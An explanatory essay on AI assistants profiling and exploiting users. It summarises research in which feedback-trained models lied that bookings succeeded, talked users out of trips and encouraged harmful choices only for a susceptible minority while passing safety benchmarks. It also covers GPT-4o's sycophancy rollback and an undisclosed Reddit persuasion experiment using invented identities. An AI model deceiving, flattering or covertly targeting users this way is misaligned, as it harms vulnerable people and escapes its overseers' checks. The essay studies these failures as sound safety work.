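An assistant can use an accurate estimate of who someone is to serve them or to take advantage of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with such an estimate when it is rewarded for winning the user's approval.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Simulated users gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four settings:

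- **Therapy:** a user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some users reward encouragement.
- **Booking:** a user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something harmful.
- **Politics:** a user asks a question that reveals their opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the model learned to say that a booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip so that the user would no longer want the ticket. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, because users who made those choices had a good experience in the simulation and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

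In those experiments, every user could be won over by bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes hinted that some were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and described others as people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect didn't depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could use other cues.

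This is passive observation followed by exploitation. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so the model could not test a user first. It read the available description and chose its approach. Longer conversations would allow it to probe, and a model trained with something like CURIO would be better at probing. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show much additional harm.

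Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including no susceptible user. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also failed to reveal the behaviour, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on them as before training.

The researchers' attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the benchmark scores. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. That is probably worse in one respect, because a traveller eventually discovers a missing ticket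 but may never suspect the advice to stay at home.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

The study's main weakness is that the users were simulated, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. Real drug users might not give a thumbs up to encouragement to use drugs. Williams and colleagues answer that this matters less given their 2% result, because a model can learn bad behaviour even if only a small minority of users reward it. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on feedback misled real people about whether answers were correct. That experiment supports the general mechanism, though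 with much lower stakes. It doesn't show that models pick out vulnerable people, which requires information about the individual.

### Companies that test their users

Long before chatbots, companies learned about the users of their websites through A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B and compares the results. According to Meyer's *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016. A user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was taking part in about 15 on any given day.

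Such a test isn't a probing move if the company already believes that B is better, because showing it to some users is then a cautious way to introduce it. A recommender system, by contrast, explores when it sometimes shows an item that it currently rates lower. If it showed only the items with the best record, it would never collect the data to tell whether a neglected item is better.

Exploring usually gains more than it loses. Suppose a service's current way of explaining things helps 70% of users, and a new way is equally likely to help 60% or 78%, an average of 69%. Trying the new way on 1,000 users is expected to produce 10 fewer helpful answers. If the new way proves better, using it for the next million users produces 80,000 more. If it proves worse, the service keeps the old way, so the expected gain over those million users is 40,000.

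If the new way is the bad one, the 1,000 test users get 100 fewer helpful answers between them. Most of the benefit of the test goes to other people. That may be fair if everyone takes a turn at being tested, as Bing's users more or less do.

By 2016, programs were making these choices without a person designing each test. *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that could do this for any task with a fixed list of options. It tried different options, recorded the results, and learned from them as it went.

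Sarah Bird, who worked on that service, also co-wrote an early discussion of its ethics, *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016). The paper applies three principles from research on human subjects: protecting people's autonomy, minimising their risk, and distributing risk fairly. Bird and her colleagues were especially concerned about transport and healthcare, where people often can't go elsewhere.

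Tests are harder to distribute fairly when a program chooses them. A program that explores wherever it is most uncertain will experiment most on people unlike those it already has data on, as Ji and colleagues' robot tended to do in a crowd. Members of a small minority could therefore receive more than their share of bad recommendations. Bird and colleagues also warn that some common safeguards don't work well for autonomous experimentation. An ethics board can review a plan to compare two versions of a web page, but it can't review every choice a program makes while running.

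### A product test that gave the wrong answer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

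The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable responses, so rewarding approval probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, and an A/B test, in which the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reactions over the experts' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

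By randomly assigning users to versions, a company can learn which version they rate more highly, but not whether it leaves them better off. Users may, for example, give a sycophantic model higher ratings even though it doesn't benefit them. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Assistants faced the same problem with Bob and his conspiracy theories, but here a company was doing the learning.

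The episode also gives some real-world support to Williams and colleagues' simulations, since a reward based on user feedback seems to have pushed a widely used model towards pleasing people at their expense. It doesn't confirm the simulations' result on targeting, because OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour and says only that the model's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

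If targeting did occur in a popular product, even a small percentage of users would be a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so the 2% of users who were susceptible in Williams and colleagues' simulation would have been 10 million people. Nobody knows the real share.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which users would volunteer to try a model before its release. Volunteers would know they were testing something, which removes most of the ethical objection, but they might not represent other users if they are unusually keen on new technology.

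### Persuasion without permission on Reddit

Over several months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post well over a thousand comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The other users didn't know. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a language model first estimated traits such as age, gender and political views from the recipient's earlier posts, so that the argument could suit them. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

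Members of that forum had agreed to let other people try to persuade them, but they hadn't agreed to hear a program's false life story, and the forum's rules didn't allow undisclosed AI accounts. The profiles came from passive observation of posts the recipients had already written. The experiment was manipulative mainly because the invented identities gave readers a false reason to trust the argument.

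The researchers, not the language models, decided to run this experiment. It shows that a program can read a stranger's history, form a profile and tailor its writing to that profile without the stranger noticing. These are most of the abilities an assistant would need to test someone covertly.

### Do people object to experiments?

Public anger at episodes like these could be about being tested or about what the testers did. Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, believes that people are too suspicious of testing itself. In a 2015 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, she describes how she and Christopher Chabris argued that a company also risks people's welfare when it imposes an untested policy on everyone, though usually nobody complains. They argued that running an A/B test without consent can sometimes be more ethical than trusting intuition and giving everyone A.

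In 2019 Meyer and colleagues published survey experiments in PNAS that seemed to confirm this suspicion. One group of participants rated a policy, such as rewarding teachers with bonuses. A second group rated an alternative, such as extra holiday, and a third rated an experiment that randomly assigned teachers to one or the other. On average, people found the experiment less acceptable than either policy.

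Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that this can happen even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert would each be unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that might serve either would be unacceptable to 60%. They argue that an experiment should be compared with whichever of its policies each person likes least.

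Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option, so the data didn't show which policy each person liked least. Dietvorst and colleagues paired people who had rated different policies, and used ratings from 99 new participants to estimate how closely one person's ratings of the two policies would match. The aversion to experiments disappeared in the seven scenarios they reanalysed, where the experiments averaged 3.48 for acceptability and the lower-rated policy in each pair averaged 3.44.

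Two scenarios remained, both medical. In one, a hospital director tests two ways of reminding doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Dietvorst and colleagues think people object because the director has two potentially life-saving reminders and gives each doctor only one. Meyer and colleagues didn't accept that their analysis had a problem. They said instead that their critics had "conducted an additional empirical exercise" and combined it with the original data to reach a different conclusion.

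The critics' evidence came from six studies described in *Critical Condition*, in which people found corporate experiments acceptable whenever they accepted all the policies being compared, even if the experiment involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. Mazar and colleagues ran seven replications and concluded that aversion to experiments is "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the one replication that closely copied the original study reproduced its result, while the other six changed the scenarios in several ways.

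Much of this dispute is about what to compare an experiment with, and both sides' numbers can be right, because people may rate an experiment below the average of its policies but no lower than the worst of them. The dispute hardly matters for an assistant that deliberately gives a poor answer to see how a user reacts. One of the policies in that experiment is to give people a poor answer and let them think it is good, which most people would reject even outside an experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues make a similar point about the dating site OkCupid, which caused outrage by lying to customers about how well they matched.

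An honest comparison between two good answering styles is harder to judge. The critics' evidence suggests that most users wouldn't mind, while Meyer and colleagues' evidence suggests that some would, though perhaps without good reason. Telling users would probably help. Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency above every other feature of a social media experiment, including its purpose and its effects. But all of this research asks people to judge experiments from a distance, and someone who discovers that an assistant they confide in has been testing them may react much more strongly.

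### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains rules that bear on covert tests. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. It must not manipulate people, and passing off a watered-down answer as its full effort counts as dishonesty. That would rule out the worse-answer test, however much Claude learned about the user from it. Under a further guideline, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, which would cover many subtler tests too.

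OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. The update was sycophantic anyway, because the training rewarded something else and no test before release checked whether the model followed the rule. A rule against covert tests would need its own check. One possible check is to give a model two versions of the same task, where learning about the user would help later in only one, and see whether its first answer is worse in that version.
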